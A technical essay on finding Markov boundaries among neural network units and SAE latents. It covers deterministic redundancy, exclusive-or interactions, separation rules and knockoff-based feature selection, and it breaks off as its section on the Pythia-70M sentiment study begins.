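In a language model, a single neuron can screen off the output from the input, because the inputs are discrete. If the neuron's exact value differs on every sentence in a dataset, that value identifies the sentence and therefore determines the output. The neuron is then a Markov blanket by itself, regardless of how later layers use it. A practical test would miss this because it would have to predict the output from tiny differences in the neuron's value. But the example shows that exact screening off is not enough to explain the output.

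### Partial correlations of 0/0

The Fisher z test has a separate difficulty with exact relations. Suppose x has a standard Gaussian distribution. The correlation of y is then 0.86 with x, 0.86 with h₁ and 1 with h₂, while x and h₁ have a correlation of 1 with each other. When Grow-Shrink tests x given h₁, the formula from the five-variable example gives

ρ(y, x | h₁) = (0.86 − 0.86 × 1) / √[(1 − 0.86²)(1 − 1²)] = 0/0.

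Regressing x on h₁ leaves residuals of exactly zero, so their correlation with y is undefined. On a computer, rounding often makes these residuals tiny but nonzero. The program then correlates y with rounding error, and the result can be almost anything.

The test of h₂ given h₁ also gives the wrong answer. Given h₁, h₂ is independent of y, but their partial correlation is 1, because a straight line in h₁ cannot fit the bend in the ReLU and leaves the same residuals for h₂ as for y. Grow-Shrink therefore adds h₂. In the shrinking phase, the test of h₁ given h₂ is 0/0 again, this time because a linear fit on h₂ leaves no residual in y. If the program treats 0/0 as independence, it removes h₁ and returns {h₂}.

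So a flawed test finds the parent, where a perfect test returned h₁, but only by luck. If all the inputs are positive, the ReLU changes nothing, every correlation is 1, and every test after the first variable is added evaluates to 0/0.

### Whole layers and restricted pools

The chain is a special case of a general result. If every path from the input to the output passes through at least one unit in a set, the values of the units in that set determine the output, because the rest of the calculation can be done from them alone. The set is therefore a Markov blanket for the output.

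Any complete layer is a Markov blanket for the output if no connection skips it. An ordinary network with 12 hidden layers therefore has 13 such blankets, the input and each hidden layer. The graph supplies only one of them, the last hidden layer.

In a transformer, the residual stream at all positions screens off the output, but the neurons of one multilayer perceptron do not, because the stream carries information around them. After the final layer, the stream at the last position is enough to predict the next token.

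A complete layer is often far larger than a boundary. Suppose 100 units each compute a weighted sum of the same two inputs, before any nonlinearity, and no two units have proportional weights. Any two of the sums then determine both inputs, and therefore the output. If no single unit determines the output, each of the 4,950 pairs is a boundary.

A search over the whole network can therefore return the last layer, which researchers already know from the architecture, or an arbitrary substitute for it. The search becomes informative when they restrict the candidates, for example to the SAE latents of one layer. A Markov boundary within such a pool is a minimal subset of latents that, once known, leaves the others with no further information about the target. This subset need not determine the target completely, so it is more likely to be unique.

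Redundancy can remain within the pool. An SAE usually has more latents than its layer has dimensions, so before the nonlinearity the latents are exact functions of one another, like the 100 units. Setting most of them to zero discards information and should break many of these exact relations, though not the strong correlations. (The pool also omits the reconstruction error, which matters in the Pythia-70M case below.)

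*Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) shows how to check whether a boundary is unique. It calls a variable essential if every boundary contains it, and proves that there is only one boundary exactly when the essential variables form a blanket by themselves. A latent is essential if the target still depends on it given all the other candidates. None of the three variables in the chain passes this test. Researchers could report the essential latents separately from those that have substitutes, but a test that conditions on every other latent needs a very large sample.

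### Logits, sampled tokens and labels

The choice of target matters as much as the choice of candidates. A language model's raw output is a list of logits, one score for each possible next token. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. The input text determines the logits exactly, so they behave like y in the chain.

Sampling a token adds randomness but does not make the boundary unique. The draw depends on the text only through the logits, so anything that fixes the logits also screens off the token. In the chain, adding independent noise to y leaves x, h₁ and h₂ as three separate boundaries. With the noise, ρ(y, h₁ | h₂) becomes 0 instead of 0/0, but the test of x given h₁ remains undefined because noise in y does not change the exact relation between x and h₁.

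Sampling also requires more data. Suppose the probability of "he" is 0.5 when a latent is off and 0.6 when it is on. A researcher who records the probabilities sees the difference directly, but one who records only sampled tokens needs nearly 400 samples in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Logits therefore seem the better target for finding what drives the model's computation, as long as the tests can handle exact relations.

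A dataset label, such as a human judgement that a review is positive, is a different kind of target because the network does not produce it. The text screens off the label from every activation, but a later layer may have discarded information about the label. Suppose the label in the chain records whether x is below −1. Then h₁ determines the label, but h₂ is zero for every negative input, including both −2 and −0.5, so the last layer is no longer a blanket. A search with this target would select h₁ for a distinction that has no effect on the output. It therefore finds where information about the label is available, not what the network uses.

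### Separation rules for deterministic graphs

If the graph is known, better rules can find the independences that d-separation misses. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proposed D-separation, with a capital D, for graphs in which some variables are exact functions of their parents. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, prove that a simple procedure is equivalent:

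1. Start with the conditioning set Z.
2. Add every functional variable whose parents are all in the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.
3. Apply ordinary d-separation with the enlarged set.

In the chain, conditioning on x adds h₁, h₂ and y to the conditioning set. The path from h₁ to y passes through h₂, so it is now blocked, and the rule correctly finds y ⟂ h₁ | x.

Whether D-separation implies y ⟂ h₂ | h₁ depends on whether an endpoint can block a path. Under the usual convention, only a variable between the endpoints can, and the path from h₂ to y has none, so D-separation does not imply this independence. Garrabrant and colleagues state that D-separation does not cover their example of the mean, which has the same form. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) introduces a related rule, B-separation, in which an endpoint determined by the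 conditioning set also blocks the path. The table applies the three rules to every independence between y and one other variable, given a third.

| Independence | d-separation | D-separation, endpoints not counted | B-separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ⟂ x given h₁ | found | found | found |
| y ⟂ x given h₂ | found | found | found |
| y ⟂ h₁ given h₂ | found | found | found |
| y ⟂ h₁ given x | missed | found | found |
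| y ⟂ h₂ given x | missed | missed | found |
| y ⟂ h₂ given h₁ | missed | missed | found |

B-separation still misses some independences because it follows determination only from parents to children. Knowing the unit g = 3x fixes x, but B-separation does not treat x as fixed when only its child g is given. It therefore misses y ⟂ h₂ | g. Finding that independence requires knowing that g is an invertible function of x, which the graph does not show.

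Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this limitation by not using a graph. They describe every variable as a function of independent background factors. The history of a variable is, roughly, the set of factors it depends on once the conditioning value is known. Given h₁, y is constant and depends on no factor, so its history is empty and it is independent of everything. They prove that their criterion finds exactly the independences that hold however the factors are distributed. They say they are interested in applying these ideas to neural network interpretability but do not develop the application. Applying them to language models would first require expressing text in terms of independent factors, because the words in a text are not independent of each other.

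All of these rules assume a known structure, and inferring that structure from data is harder. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, note that observational data cannot reveal the direction of an exact linear relation between two variables. For example, the data fit x = h₁/2 as well as h₁ = 2x. The ReLU does provide some evidence of direction, because h₁ determines h₂ but h₂ = 0 does not determine h₁.

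Yang and colleagues can recover some linear systems that include exact relations. One of their conditions is that every variable has an independent source of variation that its direct cause lacks. No hidden unit in the chain meets that condition. In a fully connected network, units beyond the first hidden layer generally depend on the same inputs as the units that feed them, so they would fail it too.

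### Information equivalence and lists of boundaries

Lemeire, Meganck and colleagues conclude that when variables determine one another, one cannot tell from their information content which is the direct cause. They call this information equivalence. *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) formally defines two sets X and Y as equivalent for a target T, given Z, if T depends on each of them given Z but becomes independent of either one once the other is also known. The intersection property holds exactly when no such pair exists.

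Equivalent sets can differ in size. In an example from the same paper, A has the same information about T as C, and B has the same information as D and E together. Another variable, F, has no substitute, so the Markov boundaries of T are {A, B, F}, {C, B, F}, {A, D, E, F} and {C, D, E, F}. An algorithm that reported only {A, B, F} would not show that A and B were replaceable.

An algorithm that checks for equivalence can record several possible arrows, which Lemeire and colleagues call equivalent edges, instead of deleting a true one. In the chain, it would leave open whether x, h₁ or h₂ is the parent of y. Yang and colleagues point out that most structure-learning methods adapted to deterministic relations come with no description of which structures they can identify.

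Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, take a different approach and list all the boundaries. Their family of algorithms, TIE\*, repeats an ordinary search on reduced versions of the data. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* describes the procedure, which on the chain works as follows:

1. Run a search such as Grow-Shrink on all the variables, which returns {h₁}.
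2. Remove h₁ and search again, which returns {x} or {h₂}.
3. Check whether the new set is also a Markov blanket in the original data.
4. Continue removing variables from the boundaries found until no new one appears.

With reliable tests, this recovers {x}, {h₁} and {h₂}, but it doesn't identify which of them contains the parent. The list can also become unmanageably long. If each of the 20 latents in a boundary has one exact substitute, the boundary has 2²⁰ versions, or more than a million. Statnikov and colleagues compared TIE\* with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 data sets from several fields. The comparison supports using TIE\* on ordinary data with a moderate number of alternatives, but a layer with thousands of overlapping latents could be much harder.

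### Grouping units, adding noise and intervening

If the redundancy lies within groups of units, one can treat each group as a single vector-valued variable. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl et al., 2025) gives the example of sea surface temperatures across the Pacific and air pressure across the Atlantic. Neighbouring grid points may nearly determine one another, but this is not a problem if the question is only whether one region affects the other.

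In a network, a vector could be an attention head's output or a cluster of latents that tend to be active together. Grouping units this way removes the need to choose among redundant units within a group, but it cannot show which of them matters. Treating whole layers as vectors does not help, because each layer is an exact function of the one before, so the same problem arises as in the chain, with vectors in place of numbers.

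The tests also become harder as the vectors grow. Ninad and colleagues warn that the usual shortcut, replacing each vector with an average or with its direction of greatest variation, can miss real links. For example, keeping only the direction of greatest variation discards an effect that runs through the direction of second-greatest variation.

Adding noise restores faithfulness more directly, but the noise has to enter the network's calculation. If every hidden unit receives its own independent noise and passes the result on, h₂ contains variation that x and h₁ lack, and {h₂} becomes the only boundary of y. If a researcher instead adds noise to the recorded values after the network has run, no recorded variable fully determines y. The recorded x, h₁ and h₂ then each carry some information about y that the other two lack, so the boundary includes all three.

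The noise can be small in a linear system. Suppose the inputs are positive, so the ReLU has no effect, and h₁, h₂ and y each receive noise of the same small variance. The partial correlation of y and h₂ given h₁ is then 0.71, however small that variance is. In a real network, a linear test may leave more variation unexplained because of the nonlinearities than because of the added noise, and larger noise changes the behaviour under study.

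*On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) shows when noise restores the intersection property for continuous variables. Roughly, the possible combinations of values must form one connected region, or separate regions that overlap along one of the axes. Suppose two units are both near 0 on some inputs and both near 10 on the rest, and the noise never exceeds 1. Either unit alone still identifies an input's group, so a target that depends only on the group has two Markov boundaries, each consisting of one unit. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so in theory it connects the groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 a sample would almost never contain the values that connect them.

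Injecting noise into a running network is already a mild intervention, and replacing a unit's value entirely reveals the causal order of the chain. If h₁ takes random values unrelated to x, y depends on h₁ and no longer on x. If h₂ takes random values, y depends on h₂ and no longer on x or h₁, so h₂ is the parent of y. Setting g has no effect on y, so g is not a cause of y.

*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Lippe, Cohen and Gavves, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm called ENCO. It searches for the graph whose predictions carry over best from ordinary data to data in which one variable at a time takes random values. Lippe and colleagues guarantee that, with interventions on every variable, ENCO converges to the correct graph under conditions that do not strictly include faithfulness. They also report that it handles deterministic variables. On graphs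 with 1,000 variables, it made less than one error on average, in under nine hours.

The guarantee assumes no hidden common causes, although an extension can detect some of them. For the network's own units, ENCO would mostly recover connections that researchers can already read from the weights. It could be more useful for SAE latents in different layers, whose connections are not in the weights in any simple form. Interventions can also create states that never occur naturally, such as a negative value of h₂.

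### Summaries that replace many units

All of these methods choose among the given variables or groups of them. Sometimes no small subset screens off the output, but a function of many variables does. Suppose y is the average of 100 independent units. Leaving out any unit loses information, so the only Markov boundary contains all 100. Their sum is a single number, and it screens off y from all of them. Such sums are common in networks because each unit first computes a sum of its inputs.

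In *Computing Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth (2021) simulated 50,000 Gaussian variables, each a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise. The graph connected variables that were close together on a plane. Wentworth picked two distant neighbourhoods, A with 109 variables and B with 129, and asked how many numbers would summarize everything in A that was relevant to B.

For Gaussian variables, the answer comes from the matrix Σ_BA, which contains the covariance of every variable in B with every variable in A. The best prediction of B from A is

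Σ_BA Σ_AA⁻¹ A,

where Σ_AA contains the covariances within A, and all variables have mean zero. If Σ_BA has rank r, this prediction depends on A through only r weighted sums, and those sums screen off B from the rest of A. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate patterns ordered by strength, gives the rank as the number of patterns with nonzero strength.

Wentworth found at most seven such patterns, and probably about three, since the smaller values were within the likely range of numerical error. Replacing B with a third neighbourhood gave at most eight, again probably about three. The two strongest patterns in A were nearly the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. Wentworth reads the summary's weights directly from these patterns. Strictly, the weights need to be corrected for correlations within A, but this doesn't change the number of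 sums.

The variables on the outer edge of a neighbourhood form a Markov blanket that separates its interior from everything outside. As Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood, the number of edge variables grew while the size of the summary stayed flat. A search restricted to subsets of variables would therefore return more and more variables to capture information that fits into a few numbers.

Wentworth suggests that the method could apply directly to a machine learning model if linear approximations worked very well, the variables were close to Gaussian, and most parts of the network were many steps apart. Transformers fit these conditions poorly because their residual stream gives each component a direct route to the later layers, so few parts are far apart. In simulations on random graphs, where variables are also only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and often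 differed from one distant neighbourhood to another.

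## An exclusive-or unit, which one-at-a-time tests miss

The deterministic chain had several Markov boundaries, and a search could return any of them. An exclusive-or unit has exactly one boundary, but Grow-Shrink and IAMB return an empty set.

X and Z are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1. Their exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Y equals this result, but flipped with probability 0.1. The graph is X → Y ← Z. The table gives the probability that Y is 1.

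| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Z unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| X unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Y has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning X alone leaves the probability at 0.5, so X carries 0 bits about Y, and so does Z. For someone who knows both coins, the only uncertainty left is whether the result flipped, which amounts to

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits.

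The pair therefore carries about 0.53 bits.

The boundary {X, Z} is unique because every combination of values has positive probability, which guarantees the intersection property. The composition property fails, however, because Y is independent of each coin but not of the two together.

### Both searches stop at the first step

As with the earlier noise-free exclusive-or, Grow-Shrink finds Y independent of each coin and adds neither. IAMB calculates a mutual information of 0 for each coin, tests one of them and stops. HITON, PCMB and KIAMB fail for the same reason. Total Conditioning fails too, because the best linear prediction of Y gives each coin a coefficient of zero.

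In a finite sample, a false positive can lead the search to the right answer. At the 5% level, at least one of the two tests wrongly reports a dependence about 10% of the time. If X enters S this way, Z is now dependent on Y given X, so the algorithm adds Z and returns {X, Z}. The algorithm therefore succeeds about one time in ten, and a larger sample does not raise that rate.

An empty result is a sign that something is wrong, but Grow-Shrink can also miss features without returning an empty set. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2021) describe a variant where this happens in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*. A third coin, W, switches the exclusive-or on, and when W is 0, Y is 0 apart from the random flips. If W is fair, Y is 1 with probability 0.5 when W is 1 and 0.1 when W is 0, so Grow-Shrink finds W. It still misses X and Z and returns {W}, which provides only 0.15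 of the 0.41 bits of information about Y that the three coins provide together. A researcher could detect the gap by training a flexible predictor on all the candidates and comparing it with one that uses only the selected set.

### Balanced inputs hide the coins

X is invisible on its own because Z is fair. The probability that Y is 1 changes by

0.8 × (1 − 2 · P(Z = 1))

when X goes from 0 to 1. If Z is 1 on 70% of inputs, the probability falls from 0.66 to 0.34, and X carries 0.075 bits about Y. Z still carries none, because X is fair, but it becomes dependent on Y once X is in S. Grow-Shrink then finds both.

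A slight imbalance in Z helps only in a large sample. If Z is 1 on 51% of inputs, the change is 0.016, and a test at the 5% level needs about 31,000 samples to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

An exact balance is unlikely to occur naturally, but researchers create it on purpose. Suppose the target is whether a sentence is grammatical, and the candidates include one latent for a plural subject and one for a plural verb. The sentence is ungrammatical when exactly one of them is on. Using equal numbers of all four combinations is a standard way to remove confounds, but it makes each latent by itself uninformative about grammaticality.

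One-at-a-time tests are less likely to miss an exclusive-or unit on ordinary text, where features are often rare. If X and Z are each on for 1% of inputs, the change is 0.78, because they are so rarely on together that the exclusive-or behaves almost like a plain "or". A researcher with a balanced dataset could therefore repeat the search on an unbalanced part of it, for example after dropping half of the sentences with plural verbs. This takes little extra work, but the researcher has to guess which feature to unbalance.

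### Conditioning on one more variable

Marx and colleagues replace causal faithfulness with a weaker assumption, 2-adjacency faithfulness. Ordinary faithfulness implies that two variables joined by an arrow are dependent whatever else is known. Under 2-adjacency faithfulness, the dependence may instead appear only when a third variable, from the Markov blanket, is also known. In that case, any two of the three must be dependent given the remaining one, whatever else is known. The noisy exclusive-or meets this condition, as do some systems in which two paths of influence cancel.

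Their modified Grow-Shrink changes only the growing phase. For a target T, it works as follows:

1. Add any variable outside S that is dependent on T given S.
2. Add any variable outside S that is dependent on T given S and one further variable.
3. Repeat until neither step adds anything, then shrink as before.

In the example, step 1 finds nothing. Step 2 tests X given Z. When Z is 0, the probability that Y is 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as X goes from 0 to 1, so X enters S. Z then passes the ordinary test given X.

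The shrinking phase tests each variable given the rest of S, so it tests X given Z and Z given X. It finds a dependence both times and keeps both coins. It would remove them only if it tested each coin alone.

Marx and colleagues prove that this algorithm returns the Markov boundary under the causal Markov condition, 2-adjacency faithfulness and one extra assumption about spouses. Roughly, the extra assumption is that T becomes dependent on a spouse given their shared child and any partner variable needed to detect an influence on that child. The only exception they identify seems to require one parent of the child to determine another exactly. A network's output has no children, so the extra assumption matters only for targets inside the network.

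The proof also requires correct tests and no hidden common causes. 2-adjacency faithfulness still fails when units are redundant, because if another unit X′ always equals X, then Y is independent of X given Z and X′.

A search that starts from all the candidates and removes the unnecessary ones would also find X and Z. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* reports simulations in which composition fails and an assumption-free algorithm does much better than Peña and colleagues' method at judging whether the boundary is unique. But those simulations had only about ten variables, so the statistical tests were much stronger than they would be with thousands of latents.

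### Interactions of three or more variables

The modified algorithm still misses a three-way parity, where Y is 1 if an odd number of three fair coins are 1. Y is independent of any two of the coins together, so testing one coin while conditioning on another finds no dependence.

Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026) generalise the idea in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*. Their algorithm, kOMB, looks for dependences that appear only when conditioning on up to k other variables. Detecting an exclusive-or requires k = 1, and detecting a three-way parity requires k = 2.

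In tests on a noisy three-way parity with 100 samples per search, Grow-Shrink averaged an F1 score of 0.025, kOMB with k = 1 averaged 0.050, and kOMB with k = 2 scored 1.000 every time. An F1 score of 1 means the search returned exactly the right set.

Looking at several variables together also helped when faithfulness held. In another test, Y was usually 1 when exactly one of the three coins was 1. Each coin alone was only weakly related to Y, since the probability that Y is 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when the coin goes from 0 to 1. Grow-Shrink scored 0.313, and kOMB with k = 2 again scored 1.000.

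Larger values of k can also make the results worse. On Barley, a standard benchmark network whose variables take many values, raising k from 1 to 2 lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.31 with 5,000 samples. Lee and colleagues explain that the larger conditioning sets left the tests with too little power. The running time also rose from 58 to 336 seconds, while Grow-Shrink took under 2 seconds.

### The cost of testing pairs

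An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs of latents and 5.9 trillion triples. The modified growing phase may also have to recheck the pairs each time S changes.

Testing pairs takes modestly more data than testing single latents. At a 5% error rate, correcting for 537 million pair tests raises the threshold for a test statistic to about 6.5, compared with 4.8 for 32,768 single tests, so detecting an effect of a given size takes about 1.8 times as many samples. Rarely active latents are a bigger problem, because two independent latents that are each on for 1% of inputs are both on for only one input in 10,000.

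The computing time depends on the test. One simple test multiplies the two latents' centred values and correlates the product with Y. For the two coins, this correlation is 0.8 in absolute value. A single matrix multiplication can run this test on every pair. With 10,000 samples, that takes about ten trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. A flexible test that took a millisecond per pair would need six days to test every pair once.

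Geneticists already run larger searches. Murk and DeWan (2016), in *Exhaustive Genome-Wide Search for SNP-SNP Interactions Across 10 Human Diseases*, tested about 45 billion pairs of genetic variants for each disease and found no interaction that was significant in both the main and replication samples. *Stability of Bivariate GWAS Biomarker Detection* reports that graphics processors cut the time for one type of exhaustive pair search from an estimated several years to about six hours.

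There are several ways to test fewer pairs:

- **Search within layers.** If the 32,768 latents come equally from eight layers, testing only pairs in the same layer leaves 67 million. This misses interactions between layers, which the residual stream makes possible.
- **Use the weights.** Keeping the 1,000 latents with the strongest direct connections to the target leaves about 500,000 pairs. This can miss latents that act through intermediate components, or many weak connections that add up.
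- **Screen by single effects.** Pairing only latents that are visible by themselves is cheap, but it discards every pure exclusive-or.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, offer some support for screening by single effects. They masked words or image patches in the inputs to two models and identified the most influential interactions. When they dropped one feature from an influential combination, the smaller combination was also among the most influential more than 80% of the time on average. But in genetics, *Filter-free exhaustive odds ratio-based genome-wide interaction approach pinpoints evidence for interaction* tested all 153 pairs of 18 variants with known individual effects on psoriasis and found no significant interactions.

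Faster algorithms can find X and Z without checking every pair. Among inputs where Y is 1, X and Z differ 90% of the time, whereas two independent fair coin flips would differ half the time. The task is therefore to find one correlated pair among many independent variables, which computer scientists call the light bulb problem. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) gives a solution whose running time grows more slowly than the number of pairs. But SAE latents have many correlations unrelated to the target, so this guarantee does not directly apply to them.

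Interventions may take the least work of the alternatives. Switching either X or Z flips the exclusive-or on any input, so changing one latent at a time reveals both coins without any pair tests. The researcher must average the absolute changes, because the signed changes cancel. Switching X on raises Y when Z is 0 and lowers it when Z is 1.

### Searching one layer later

A network can compute the exclusive-or, without the random flips, using two hidden units:

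- h₁ = ReLU(X + Z)
- h₂ = ReLU(X + Z − 1)
- Y = h₁ − 2h₂

These units are easier to find than the coins. The correlation of Y with h₂ is −0.58, so Grow-Shrink with linear tests adds h₂. Given h₂, the partial correlation of Y and h₁ is 1, so Grow-Shrink adds h₁ and returns both parents of Y. The search fails only if the candidates come from a layer before the one that combines them.

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, found a similar pattern in two-layer transformers trained to predict rows of cells in which each new value was the three-way parity of a cell and its two neighbours. In models that had learned the rule, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) read the parity no better than chance after the first layer, but with 98.4% accuracy after the second. A search among first-layer features might need k = 2, whereas the parity is available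 directly after the second layer.

### Exclusive-ors in trained networks

Researchers knew well before 2025 that networks could learn such functions. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) recounts how Daniely and Malach showed that two-layer networks can learn parities of a few inputs, and how Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. As with exclusive-or, if the two inputs are independent and uniformly random, their modular sum is independent of each input taken alone.

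*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies modular multiplication in transformers. In this task, the inputs are not fully hidden from one-at-a-time tests, because a factor of zero always gives a product of zero.

A small network can combine only a limited number of inputs. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that in a one-layer attention model, h heads cannot compute the parity of h + 1 bits, but h + 1 heads can. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) trained ordinary feed-forward networks on parity, and they learned it for up to six bits with one or two layers and up to seven with three or four. Even seven bits would require kOMB to use k = 6, which takes far too much computation for thousands of latents.

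It is less clear whether language models use exclusive-ors. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) discusses evidence that linear probes can read the exclusive-or of unrelated features from a model's activations. This may be an accidental by-product of other computations. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that in a toy model, reading out an exclusive-or required much larger weights than reading out one of its inputs. A probe's success doesn't show that the exclusive-or affects the output.

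Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured effects on the output directly. They removed random subsets of the 16 most active SAE latents on each prompt and recorded the effect on behaviours such as subject-verb agreement. They then calculated the share of the variation left unexplained by the sum of the latents' separate effects. For a pure exclusive-or of two active latents, that share would be 100%. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was about 2%.

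The median share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but many of the values were small. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 steering directions (vectors meant to change a model's behaviour) to Llama-3.1 8B. The directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation in its responses to exam questions unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%.

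The small interactions on ordinary prompts are encouraging for one-at-a-time searches, but they do not rule out exclusive-ors, because Ma and colleagues removed only latents that were already active. If X is on and Z is off, removing X changes the output, which looks like an ordinary single effect. The interaction would appear only on prompts where both latents were among the 16 most active.

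## Selecting sentiment features in Pythia-70M with knockoff variables

The systems so far were small enough to write out in full. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), Enkhbayar searched the language model Pythia-70M for SAE latents that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. The search used Model-X knockoffs, which Candès, Fan and colleagues introduced in *Panning for Gold* (2016) and applied to the genetics of Crohn's disease. This method looks for the same kind of set as Grow-Shrink and IAMB, but it tests all the candidates at once, each against a synthetic copy of itself. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of irrelevant variables in the selection over repetitions of the whole experiment.

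### How knockoffs work

Suppose that X₁ affects the target Y, and that X₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁ but adds no information about Y once X₁ is known. X₂ will still be correlated with Y. It would usually predict Y better than a control made by shuffling its values among the samples, because shuffling destroys the correlation with X₁. A knockoff of X₂ is a fairer control because it keeps the correlation of 0.8 with X₁.

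The method calls a candidate Xⱼ null if Y ⟂ Xⱼ given all the other candidates. To find the candidates that are not null, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Build a knockoff X̃ⱼ of every candidate without using Y. Swapping any of the candidates with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all these variables unchanged.
2. Fit a model that predicts Y from the candidates and the knockoffs together.
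3. For each candidate, calculate Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, where βⱼ is the candidate's coefficient and β̃ⱼ is its knockoff's.
4. Find the smallest threshold t > 0 at which

(1 + number of candidates with W ≤ −t) / (number of candidates with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the target false discovery rate, and select every candidate with W ≥ t.

If Xⱼ is null, swapping it with its knockoff does not change the distribution of the data, but it reverses the sign of Wⱼ. A null candidate is therefore equally likely to have a positive or a negative W, so we can estimate how many null candidates have W at or above t by counting the candidates with W at or below −t. Candès and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is then at most q for any sample size, any relationship between Y and the candidates, and any model in step 2 that treats candidates and knockoffs alike.

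Because of the added 1, the method must select at least ten candidates or none when q = 0.1, so it could never return a Markov boundary of three latents.

Step 1 is easiest when the candidates are Gaussian with a known covariance matrix Σ. The knockoffs are then

X̃ = X − XΣ⁻¹S + noise,

where X is a row of centred values, S is a diagonal matrix with entries sⱼ, and the noise is Gaussian with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. Each knockoff has the same covariance with the other candidates as its original does, and its covariance with the original itself is lower than the original's variance by sⱼ. A large sⱼ makes the two easy to tell apart, but correlations among the candidates limit it. If two candidates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and both use the same s, it can be at most 0.4, so each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.6 with its original. If the candidates' correlation is 0.99,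 that minimum rises to 0.98, and even a relevant candidate will often fail to beat its knockoff.

### When the non-null variables form the Markov boundary

The non-null candidates are the essential variables from the discussion of deterministic networks, so they form a Markov boundary exactly when only one boundary exists. Candès and colleagues say that weak regularity conditions guarantee a unique boundary. In their example of what those conditions exclude, X₁ and X₂ are independent Gaussian variables, X₃ = X₁ − X₂, and Y equals X₁ + X₂ plus noise. Any two of the three candidates determine the third, so each pair is a boundary and all three candidates are null. A perfect knockoff procedure would select nothing, although the candidates together predict Y well. Adding a little independent noise to X₃ makes {X₁, X₂} the only boundary.

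In logistic regression and related models, if no candidate is perfectly predictable from the others, the non-null candidates are exactly those with nonzero coefficients in the true model.

Both inputs of an exclusive-or are non-null, but whether knockoffs detect them depends on the model in step 2. Like Total Conditioning, a regression without interaction terms misses them, but a random forest could detect them.

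### Why every conditional independence test needs assumptions

Step 1 requires the joint distribution of the candidates, which researchers rarely know, but no method can avoid assumptions altogether. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves a limit on tests of X ⟂ Y | Z when the variables have a continuous joint distribution. If a test has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution, it detects any dependent one at most 5% of the time, which is no better than reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

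He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the reason in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*. Let A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus independent noise. A and B are independent given C, but if you don't examine that digit, they look strongly dependent and C looks irrelevant. For any real dependence, there is a conditionally independent distribution of this sort that a given test cannot distinguish from it. A test that never gives a false alarm on such distributions therefore can't detect the real dependence.

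The theorem leaves open whether a test could do better if its false positive rate only had to approach 5% as the sample grows, at a different speed for each distribution. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that even such a test cannot reliably detect every dependence in large samples. For any such test, there are dependent distributions on which it detects the dependence barely more than 5% of the time. However, Sutherland also constructs such a test whose detection rate is at least slightly above 5% on every dependent distribution.

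Hidden decimal digits are unlikely to be a problem in a language model. He and colleagues also doubt that the theorem explains why these tests commonly fail in practice. In the kernel tests they study, false positives come from errors in estimating how A and B each depend on C.

There are several ways to make the problem solvable:

- **Let Z take only a few values.** The researcher can then split the data by value and test ordinary independence within each part. This doesn't help with 511 conditioning latents, because almost every sentence has its own combination of values.
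- **Assume that regressions on Z are accurate.** Shah and Peters propose regressing X and Y on Z and testing whether the residuals are correlated. This test is valid if the regressions' errors shrink fast enough, but it misses the exclusive-or even when it conditions on the right coin. Given Z, the residuals of X and Y have a covariance of 0.2 when Z is 0 and −0.2 when Z is 1, and the two cancel.
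- **Know the distribution of X given Z.** Knockoffs take this route.

The last option suits language models well because researchers can learn how the latents vary together from activations on millions of sentences, without the human work of labelling them.

### The Pythia-70M study

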